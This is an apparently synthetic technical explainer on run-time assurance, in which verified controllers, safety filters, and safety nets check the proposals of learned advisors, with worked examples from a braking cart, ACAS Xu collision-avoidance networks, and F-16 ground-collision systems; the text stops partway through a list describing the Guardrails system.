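# Safety assurance for learned advisory systems that feed verified controllers

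## How a learned advisor and a verified controller fit together

Some machines split control between two components. An advisor, usually a neural network or another machine-learned model, proposes actions but cannot carry them out. A verified controller, whose safety rests on proof or certification evidence, decides what the machine does. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. They monitor an untrusted component during operation and override it when necessary, so they do not have to show in advance that it never errs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and air traffic control. Language models now also propose actions to robots, industrial plants and other software. Whether they need the same kind of verified controller, and how far anyone could trust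 it, depends a good deal on what made the controllers trustworthy in the older systems.

### Why learned systems resist proof

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers write down requirements and trace each one to the code that meets it. This is hard to do with a neural network because training sets its numerical weights, billions of them in a large model, and nobody can generally identify which ones implement a rule such as "do not hit the wall". Researchers have proved properties of some networks, mostly small ones, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that learned controllers are often too complex, and too prone to change, for a rigorous guarantee.

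A proof about the network may not show that the whole system is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) discusses networks that issue turn advice to aircraft on a collision course. A proof can establish that the network outputs "turn left" for a given range of inputs. This does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on the whole loop of network, aircraft and surroundings. An aircraft has to roll before its heading changes, and each new position becomes the network's next input.

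Testing alone is not enough when failures must be very rare. Commercial aviation sets the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take billions of hours, and the flying would have to start over each time the advisor was retrained.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and coworkers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute met the same difficulty in the ordinary software of the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from factories that turned down improvements. In one anecdote, a line manager blocks a better production process because the last attempt to change the control code stopped the plant. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote,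 but identical copies have the same bugs. Voting also produced what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

Their alternative, Simplex, lets the new component behave differently from the old one as long as the plant stays out of states that involve damage or injury. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps balanced upright, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse.

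The standard form of Simplex has an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple, verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. When the fast program finishes, one pass through the list shows whether it is in order. If it is not, or if a timer has run out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

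Controlling a physical system is harder than sorting because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's design, the decision module only has to establish that the baseline controller can recover from the state that follows the command, not that the command is correct. This argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted component works inside, so a design for buggy factory software also works for neural networks. One of Sha's own examples of an unverifiable component is a surgical patient pressing the button on a morphine pump.

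The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and highly optimized, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the secondary controller could still fly it. The fallback can be less capable than the normal controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex, in which the safe controller must maintain or recover safety but need not complete the rest of the mission. For example, a car's fallback controller can park at the roadside without being able to navigate to the destination.

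### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to 5 m/s². A neural network, the advisor, repeatedly proposes an acceleration to the cart's controller. The interface specifies the form, units, timing and permitted range of what passes between them, which here is one number between −5 and 2 m/s² every 0.1 s. The checker is the part of the controller that judges proposals, here a few lines of verified arithmetic. The fallback is the action the controller takes when it refuses a proposal, here full braking.

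The safe set contains the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. A cart that brakes at 5 m/s² needs *v*²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from a speed of *v* m/s, so at 10 m/s it is in the safe set if the wall is at least 10 m away. Being in the safe set is a much stronger condition than not having hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away, which has not yet broken a rule but is certain to break one.

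Since the checker gets its next chance to intervene only after 0.1 s, it has to test where the proposal would leave the cart. Suppose the advisor proposes the maximum, 2 m/s²:

- distance covered in the cycle: 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m
- speed at the end of it: 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 m/s
- distance to stop from there: 10.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 10.4 m
- gap needed now: 1.01 + 10.4 ≈ 11.4 m

The checker accepts the proposal with 11.5 m ahead but rejects it with 11.2 m, in which case the cart brakes and stops 1.2 m short of the wall. An accepted proposal always leads to a state inside the safe set, and braking from inside the set keeps the cart there. So a cart that starts in the safe set never hits the wall, whatever the advisor proposes. Hobbs and colleagues' simplest algorithm is this test, which remains valid after any retraining because it does not refer to the network.

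### Ways of joining the parts

Full braking is a crude response to a proposal that is only slightly too fast. With 11.2 m ahead, the cart could accelerate at about 0.97 m/s² and still have room to stop. A safety filter is a checker that turns an unsafe proposal into a safe action, ideally changing it as little as possible. Many filters solve a small optimization problem in every cycle, often with a barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Blending mixes the advisor's command with the fallback's, so equal parts of 2 m/s² and −5 m/s² give −1.5 m/s². A shield lists the actions permitted in each state. If the cart can only accelerate at 2 m/s², coast or brake, then with 11.2 m ahead the shield permits braking and coasting, since coasting needs 11.0 m.

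The advisor can also give higher-level advice than single commands, such as a set point or a plan. A set point is a target (for example, a speed of 8 m/s), and the verified controller chooses the commands to reach it. A plan is a sequence of steps, which a validator checks before the first step runs.

| Way of joining | What crosses the interface | What needs verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A command each cycle, to pass or replace | The safe set, the switching test and the fallback |
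| Filtering or blending | A command each cycle, to alter or mix | Filtering: a safe action always exists and the solver finds it in time. Blending: every mixture of the two commands is safe |
| Shielding | A choice from a finite set of actions | The list for each state leaves out every action that leads outside the safe set, and is never empty |
| Set-point advice | A target value | The permitted range and rate of change, and the controller that pursues the target |
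| Plan validation | A sequence of steps | The validator's rules, and that the machine executes the steps as checked |

Specialists disagree about which of these behaves best. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, rapid jumping between commands that wears out machinery, and describe optimization-based filters as the smooth alternative. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute chatter to filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. They add that a filter's optimization may have no solution or may finish late, and that blended commands can cancel each other. Both complaints about chatter look sound, since a hard switch moves the cart's command by 7 m/s² at once and a filter's smoothness depends partly on clean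 measurements.

Jäger and colleagues choose switching, which limits the advisor's freedom to the safe set that engineers have managed to prove. For a complicated machine, that set can be far smaller than the true safe set. To reduce this restriction, they prepare several fallbacks with safe sets proved for different conditions and choose among them during operation.

When the advisor produces plans, the kind of checker matters more than where it sits. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, revisit a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first attempts were valid for 40 of 100 problems. A symbolic validator, which checks each step against the rules of the task, blocks the invalid plans however many there are. When GPT-4 acted as the checker, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. Newer models would do far better, but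 a learned checker still has an error rate that someone must measure, and measure again when the model or the inputs change.

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Each checker needs another to check it, until one is simple enough to verify. Separating the advisor from its checker does not by itself provide a guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model advice in industry, has an independent evaluator rule on each proposed action, but states that it does not provide the formal guarantees of a verified run-time assurance design.

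### Five conditions

The proof about the cart, like the proof behind any design in the table, holds only under these conditions:

1. The model of the world is accurate.
2. The controller senses the state correctly.
3. The check finishes in time.
4. Nothing can bypass the check.
5. The fallback works.

Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. Stopping from 10.2 m/s now takes 13.0 m, and a cart that only just passed the check hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a similar case on the road, in which a car moves from dry asphalt onto a low-friction patch. Designers can build the worst case into the model, but if the checker uses 4 m/s², the cart must be at least 14.0 m from the wall before it may accelerate. They also have to state an operational domain,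 the conditions under which the evidence is meant to hold, and keep the machine inside it.

A small sensing error can cause a collision even when the checker's arithmetic is right. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too long, the checker accepts the proposal at a true gap of 11.0 m. It rejects the next one, but by then the cart has 9.99 m left and needs 10.4 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2 m/s. If the advisor uses the same sensor, the two components will not disagree, and one fault defeats both, which is a common-cause failure. Adding copies helps little here because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, replicated systems remain open to correlated faults and design errors. The paper applies the Simplex idea to perception, where different algorithms or different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

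Timing proofs must cover the slowest case. In the robot experiments of Jäger and colleagues, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, nearly 150 times as long, though still under a tenth of the control period. If the cart's checker misses one cycle while the motor keeps accelerating, a cart that had just enough room to stop ends up 1.4 m short. An untrusted program can cause such a delay by taking too much processor time. Sha and colleagues proposed guarding against this by counting the processor time the program uses or giving the safety software higher priority.

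They also routed an untrusted component's communication with the rest of the system through the safety unit, so that the unit could lock the component in a safe state. The cart's proof would no longer apply if a second wire ran from the advisor to the motor, or if a crash in the advisor took down the checker's operating system. Mehmood and colleagues suggest separate hardware to guard against such a crash.

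Finally, the fallback has to work when needed, perhaps after months of disuse. *Certifiable State Integrity* calls for a safety case to cover the sensors, power, processors, communication and memory that the two sides share. For example, a power cut that disables the advisor must not also release the brakes.

### Safety and usefulness

A proof that nothing bad will happen (safety) does not show that the task will get done (usefulness). Mehmood and colleagues observe that "achieving only safety is trivial", since a checker can refuse everything. A cart that never moves, for example, will never hit the wall. Similarly, a checker that requires a 20 m gap is as safe as one that requires 11.4 m, but it will never let the cart get close enough to anything to unload.

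Designers therefore check how often and how early the controller intervenes by blocking or changing a proposal. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* reports that, for neural controllers in simulated microgrids (small local power networks), the switch to the baseline controller came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. How much caution is tolerable depends on the setting. Elevator doors can reopen for no reason many times a day because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, people can nearly always take the stairs.

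Performance also depends on what the fallback can do. In Sha's sorting system, the fallback still finishes the task, but more slowly, so performance can't drop below a minimum level. The cart's fallback abandons the task, so with a bad enough advisor the cart stays safe but brakes almost all the time.

### Black-box Simplex

The original Simplex requires a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. For systems with simple linear behaviour there are standard methods. For most others, Mehmood and colleagues write, no direct method exists, and this has kept the architecture from wider use. Their black-box variant replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In each cycle:

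1. The advisor proposes a command.
2. A second planner, also unverified, builds a full sequence of commands that begins with the advisor's command and tries to end somewhere safe.
3. The checker, which must be correct, simulates the sequence. It accepts only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe forever by repeating the last command.
4. If the checker accepts, the new sequence replaces the stored one and its first command runs. If it refuses, or runs out of time, the machine carries out the next command of the sequence already in store.

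On the cart, the stored sequence might be "brake to a standstill and stay there", and the new candidate "accelerate at 2 m/s² for one cycle, then brake to a standstill and stay there". The checker simulates the candidate and finds that it needs 11.4 m. If the planner had produced nonsense, the cart would follow the stored sequence. We can prove by induction that a safe sequence is always available. The machine starts with one in store (a parked cart can stay parked), and only another safe sequence can replace it.

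A companion theorem concerns usefulness. It shows that the advisor keeps control throughout if every command it issues leaves a way to recover, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe sequence. These conditions are strong, and real planners meet them only approximately.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation with components they knew were faulty. In one test, twelve robots crossed a circle to opposite sides. The checker rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without coming closer together than 1.724 units, just above the 1.7 limit. In another test, neural networks designed for two aircraft had to keep three simulated F-16s apart. On their own, the networks let two of the aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. Under black-box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.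 With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced unnecessary detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-box Simplex allowed a separation of 1,600 feet and kept the aircraft closer to their direct routes.

The variant changes what the five conditions demand. The fallback planner no longer needs a proof, although the brakes must still respond. A slow check now makes the system less useful but not less safe, provided that the controller can cut the check off and use the stored sequence. An accurate model matters as much as before, because the checker's simulation is only as good as its equations. Where the model includes uncertainty, the checker must compute every state the machine might reach. That computation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots. Checking the aircraft is more demanding. The Python prototype simulated each aircraft's flight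 about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor checking fifteen aircraft could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions, far less than the crossing takes. Faster code or parallel processors would let it look further ahead. Mehmood and colleagues describe the remaining problem, finishing the check before the decision is due, as one of performance optimization.

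## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network backed by a table of its errors

The checkers described so far predict where a proposed action would take the machine. Engineers working on aircraft collision avoidance have built one that instead stores a list of the situations in which a particular neural network gives the wrong answer, and supplies the right answer for each. They can compile this list because the right answers already exist in a table that is too large for the aircraft's computer.

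### The table

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The current system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. It cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft has it (Katz, Moss et al., 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). But it raises many needless alerts in busy airspace, and changing one rule can have effects that are hard to foresee.

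Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Designers divide the possible encounters into a grid of states. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, a state in the horizontal table consists of seven values: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each state, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which calls for no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the advisories are for climbs and descents instead of turns.

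A computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. States in which the aircraft are too close get a large penalty. For each advisory in each state one step earlier, the computer averages over the ways the pilot and the intruder might behave, and adds small penalties for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. It stores the result as the score for that advisory in that state, then moves back another step.

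In flight, the system issues the advisory with the best score. Because sensors are imperfect, it averages each advisory's scores over several states the aircraft might be in, weighted by probability. If there are several intruders, it looks up the scores for each one and picks the advisory whose worst score across the intruders is best. Both procedures need the score of every advisory, so knowing only the best advisory in each state is not enough.

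Ordinary compression was enough for the airliner tables but not for ACAS Xu. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original horizontal table for ACAS Xu took up hundreds of gigabytes. A coarser grid reduced that to just over 2 GB, but certified avionics of the time had room for about 120 MB. Modern memory chips could easily hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

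Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the table's 600 million scores. The best two scores are often almost equal, so even a small error can swap them and change the advisory. With a standard training objective, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Penalizing errors that change the order of the scores raised this to 90–94%. The single network was too slow, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

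In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The networks were therefore about as safe as the table on average, but simulation can only reveal failures that occur in the encounters it samples.

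### Proving properties of the network

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, describes a program that can check a network's output for every input in a region. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Fixing which neurons output zero reduces the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But each network has 300 such neurons, so trying every combination of zero and positive outputs would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

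Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of "on" and "off" neurons. It builds on the simplex method for linear problems, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. An engineer states a property, and the program searches for an input that violates it. During the search, it temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the value its input should produce. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only for neurons that need repeated repair. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds throughout the region, including between sampled points.

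The team checked ten properties of the 45 networks. In 42 networks they proved that an intruder directly ahead never leads to "clear of conflict", which took nearly eight hours of computing. Other results were less tidy:

- One network was supposed to answer "clear of conflict" or repeat "weak left" after a weak left turn, given ample vertical separation. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and disagreed with the table. The team planned to retrain it.
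- The program ran out of time on a property of another network, that it never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.
- Thirty-five networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team decided that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

The last result shows how much depends on people choosing the right properties. The calculations also used rounded arithmetic, so they do not strictly guarantee a proof, although the team monitored them for errors.

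Reluplex helped to start a research field. *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses the 45 networks as a benchmark, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Reluplex's developers left the question of whether the aircraft stay apart to later work.

### Following the aircraft through the encounter

To answer that question, engineers have to analyze the whole loop of network and aircraft, known as the closed loop. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this for two open-source systems that they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. HorizontalCAS advises turns and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents. Their method has four steps:

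1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification program to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. For each such advisory, calculate everywhere the aircraft could be one second later, within set limits on how they fly.
4. Mark all the cells that those positions touch, and repeat the process from there.

If the marked set stops changing and contains no near collision, then no near collision can occur under the assumed limits. If it does contain one, a near collision may still be impossible, because the method overestimates what can happen. For instance, it treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in that cell.

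Julian and Kochenderfer proved the vertical system safe against an intruder in level flight. The proof still held when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but not at 6 ft/s². It also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, because a pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb might cross the intruder's altitude just as the network was advising a descent. The network would then reverse its advice, again too late. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

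The horizontal system was harder to verify. Checking its networks took 227 processor-hours, and the proof guaranteed at least 1,046 feet of separation only if both aircraft kept exactly to the assumed turn rates. New networks could tolerate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they did so by alerting more often. No proof succeeded with position errors of up to 5%.

These networks matched their tables on only 94.9% of states in the vertical system and 97.9% in the horizontal one. A network can therefore differ from its table fairly often and still keep the aircraft apart.

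### The encounters that the network proofs missed

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the closed-loop behavior of the 45 networks that Reluplex had examined. They made the problem as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed.

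They worked backwards from every possible near collision to find the states one second earlier that could have led to it. They rounded each state before giving it to the network, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on all of them. Whenever a path led back to a starting point outside the system's range, they replayed that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute.

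In one encounter the networks caused the near collision. An aircraft flying at 114 ft/s had an intruder behind it and to the left, at the same altitude and moving at 1,100 ft/s. If the aircraft had flown straight, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, according to a calculation from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list. But when the intruder was 54,500 feet away, the networks advised a right turn. They kept advising right turns for 54 seconds, until the two aircraft were 254 feet apart.

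In another encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. Even a correct proof that the network always orders a turn in that situation would not prevent the near collision. All ten Reluplex properties concern a single output at a single moment, while the danger in the first encounter built up over 54 successive instructions, each changing the heading by at most 3 degrees. A third failure probably occurred because the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction but a large jump in the network's input. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the near collision.

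Random simulation would have found some of these problems. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters and found an average of about 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft shared an altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude gap was closing. In 150 million simulations with a closing gap, the aircraft carrying the system flew no faster than 343 ft/s in any failure, whereas the backward search found a failure in which it flew at 964 ft/s.

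The rounded version has been proved safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, or roughly 590 to 710 knots. The present ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, so the proof overlaps with only the top of the standard's range.

### Storing the disagreements

A safety net makes the system reproduce the table exactly, rather than trying to prove general properties of the network. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built open-source safety nets for the horizontal and vertical systems (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). They trained the networks, ran them on every grid point, and stored each point where the network's advisory differed from the table's, along with the table's advisory.

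In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the stored list. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise it issues the network's. The network is the advisor, the list lookup is the checker, and the stored advisory is the fallback. The lookup does not test whether a turn is safe, and the list is valid for only one set of trained weights. While the cart's braking test remains valid however its advisor is retrained, here engineers must repeat the whole comparison after each change. They should also run it on the processor used in flight, because small differences in arithmetic could change the network's answer when two advisories score almost the same.

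The horizontal system has 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. The vertical system has nine, one for each previous advisory.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
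| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory, without a graphics chip | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

A few lines of arithmetic reproduce the size of the horizontal error list:

- grid points: 40 × 53,792 = 2,151,680
- points the networks get wrong: 0.35% of these ≈ 7,530
- storage at about 210 bytes each: 7,530 × 210 ≈ 1.58 million bytes
- in MiB (1,048,576 bytes each): about 1.5

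The same calculation for the vertical system gives about 814,000 errors. At roughly 280 bytes each, they take up nearly all of the system's 222.83 MiB. Most of that is data structure overhead. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a tighter format would need 13 bytes per horizontal entry and 17 per vertical entry, shrinking the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. ACAS X updates its advice once a second, and on a fast desktop workstation even the vertical system averages less than 50 microseconds per network run. Julian and colleagues note that up to 30 intruders may need attention within the same second, which means hundreds of runs, but 300 runs would take about 14 milliseconds at that speed. A certified system would still need a worst-case figure for aircraft hardware.

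The safety nets are about eight times smaller than the open-source table for the horizontal system and five times smaller than the one for the vertical system. Julian and Kochenderfer give the sizes of those tables as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB. Christensen and colleagues report a much larger reduction, almost a thousandfold for the horizontal system, because they compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for the real ACAS X.

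Those tables also contain every score, while the safety nets reproduce only the best advisory. A plain list of best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets as built. With the tighter format, the vertical system's safety net would be smaller than its list, but the list could be compressed too. At this scale, the experiment demonstrates the method but gives little reason to use a network.

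### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues state that their safety nets give 100% correct outputs across the entire grid. They mean that the system agrees with the table at every grid point, which is true. This guarantee is strong because it doesn't rely on sampling or statistical estimates, and they argue that it meets several of the objectives that Europe's aviation regulator sets for learned systems. However, agreement with the table does not establish that the advice will keep two aircraft apart.

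Real encounters almost never fall on a grid point. The horizontal grid has bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that is a sideways shift of nearly 1,600 feet, about three times the separation that defines a near collision. The system always returns the table's answer for the nearest grid point, so its output is predictable, but nobody has shown that this answer is good for the actual position. Rounding may also lose an advantage of the networks, since Julian and colleagues attributed some of their networks' successes over the table to smoother behaviour between grid points.

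An earlier safety net, from 2021, also covered the space between points. Its developers used verification programs to check whole regions and stored every region where they could not confirm agreement, but only for a single time value and fixed aircraft speeds. The DLR team covers more situations with a weaker guarantee in each, and leaves the extension to continuous regions for future work.

A safety net that stores only the best advisory, without the scores, is enough for one intruder at a precisely known position. But the real ACAS X combines scores to handle sensor uncertainty and multiple intruders, and it adjusts them in flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. Without the scores, the safety net cannot do this in the same way. Reproducing them as well would be harder, because networks trained on all the scores made many more errors. For the smaller vertical networks,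 the stored list of errors was typically at least ten times as long.

Even a perfect copy of the table would inherit its faults. The table that Julian and colleagues tested had 1.47 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, partly because its designers balanced safety against needless alerts and partly because some encounters cannot be resolved in time. A closed-loop analysis could reveal whether any of the failures come from the advice itself. This question is pressing for DLR's horizontal system, which fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when the two speeds were equal, since an intruder as fast and agile as its target can chase it. The system may still be safe, but the safety net's guarantee does not establish that.

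The rounding that weakens the guarantee would make such an analysis easier. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which engineers can check by running it. With speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. Applying the method to a safety net would combine evidence that it agrees with the table with evidence that the aircraft stay separated.

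The size of the error list may be the larger obstacle. The open-source horizontal system leaves out variation in speed and covers a range of only 56,000 feet, against about 85,000 in the ACAS Xu standard. The vertical system covers climb and descent rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, against 10,000 in the airliner standard. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one subsystem of a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, roughly 10,000 times as many as theirs. If its network were also wrong on 0.35% of them, the list for that subsystem alone would have 4.2 million entries and take about 880 MB in the present format. One of the newest flight management computers has 512 MB in total. Even at 21 bytes per entry, enough for five coordinates and an advisory, forty such lists would need about 3.5 GB, more than the 2 GB table that the networks were meant to replace. A full-scale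 safety net would therefore need networks with a much lower error rate or a far more compact way to store their errors.

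## F-16 flight tests: blending a pilot's commands with a backup maneuver

Flying into the ground has killed more F-16 pilots than any other kind of accident. Since the fall of 2014, F-16s with digital flight computers have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground. Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with the pilot as the advisor. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a successor called Guardrails, which takes control gradually instead of all at once. They flew it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing experimental flight software.

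### Intervening as late as possible

Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates one maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares the simulated path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system flies the maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

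In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the system, which contains no machine learning, with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

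The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because the system can't protect pilots who turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do that.

The designers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. To find that point, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues report that this led to a 1.5-second limit, under which an intervention counts as a nuisance if the system could have waited at least that long and still cleared the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets a stricter requirement. The system must use the strongest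 permitted pull-up, timed so that the aircraft's lowest point just touches the edge of the forbidden zone.

Because Auto GCAS acts so late, its sensors and maneuver have to work the first time. A faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the subsystems it relies on and stays inactive if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

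### Set invariance and barrier functions

A violent last-second recovery suits an emergency that most pilots never face, but is much less suitable when a pilot wants to fly along the edge of a restricted area for several minutes. Guardrails was designed for that kind of flying, and its safety argument rests on set invariance.

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in the set stays in it from then on. The set is control invariant if at least one controller within the machine's physical limits makes it forward invariant. The set of states above 18,700 feet is not control invariant for an aircraft, because an aircraft diving steeply at 18,710 feet will drop below 18,700 feet whatever its control inputs. The safe set of the cart in the first section is control invariant, since full braking keeps the cart in it.

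Checking invariance only requires looking at the edge of the set. Suppose a function *h* is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. Under mild conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when *h* is never decreasing at the edge (Nagumo's theorem, 1942).

A barrier function turns this into a rule that applies before the machine reaches the edge. In its simplest form, the rule is

*dh/dt* ≥ −γ*h*

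where γ is a positive constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never falls below zero. For the cart, *h* is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, *d* − *v*²/10. Working out its rate of change gives a cap on the acceleration *a*:

*a* ≤ 5(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

When the cart is moving at 10 m/s with 11.2 m ahead, *h* is 1.2 m. If γ is 10 per second, the cart may accelerate at up to 1.0 m/s², close to the 0.97 m/s² found earlier for a single control cycle. If γ is 1 per second, the cart must already be braking at 4.4 m/s² or more. A smaller γ makes the filter act earlier and more gently.

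The usual barrier-function filter solves a quadratic program in every cycle to find the command that satisfies the rule with the smallest squared difference from the proposed command. Solving it is fast once engineers have a suitable *h*, but finding one is hard for an aircraft with limited control power. The model in Guardrails has eight state variables, so a grid with only 50 values for each would have about 39 trillion points.

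### How Guardrails works

Guardrails gets round this by calculating the margin for the aircraft's present state only, in five steps:

1. **Constraint.** Engineers write each limit as a function *h*(*x*) that is at least zero when the state *x* respects it. For an altitude floor, *h* is the altitude minus the floor. If several limits apply, *h* is the smallest of their values.
2. **Backup safe set.** They choose a backup maneuver and a small set of states in which it is known to keep the aircraft safe. On the VISTA, the maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and the set contained the states in which the turn is complete.
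3. **Simulated trajectory.** In flight, the computer simulates the backup maneuver from the present state for a fixed time *T*.
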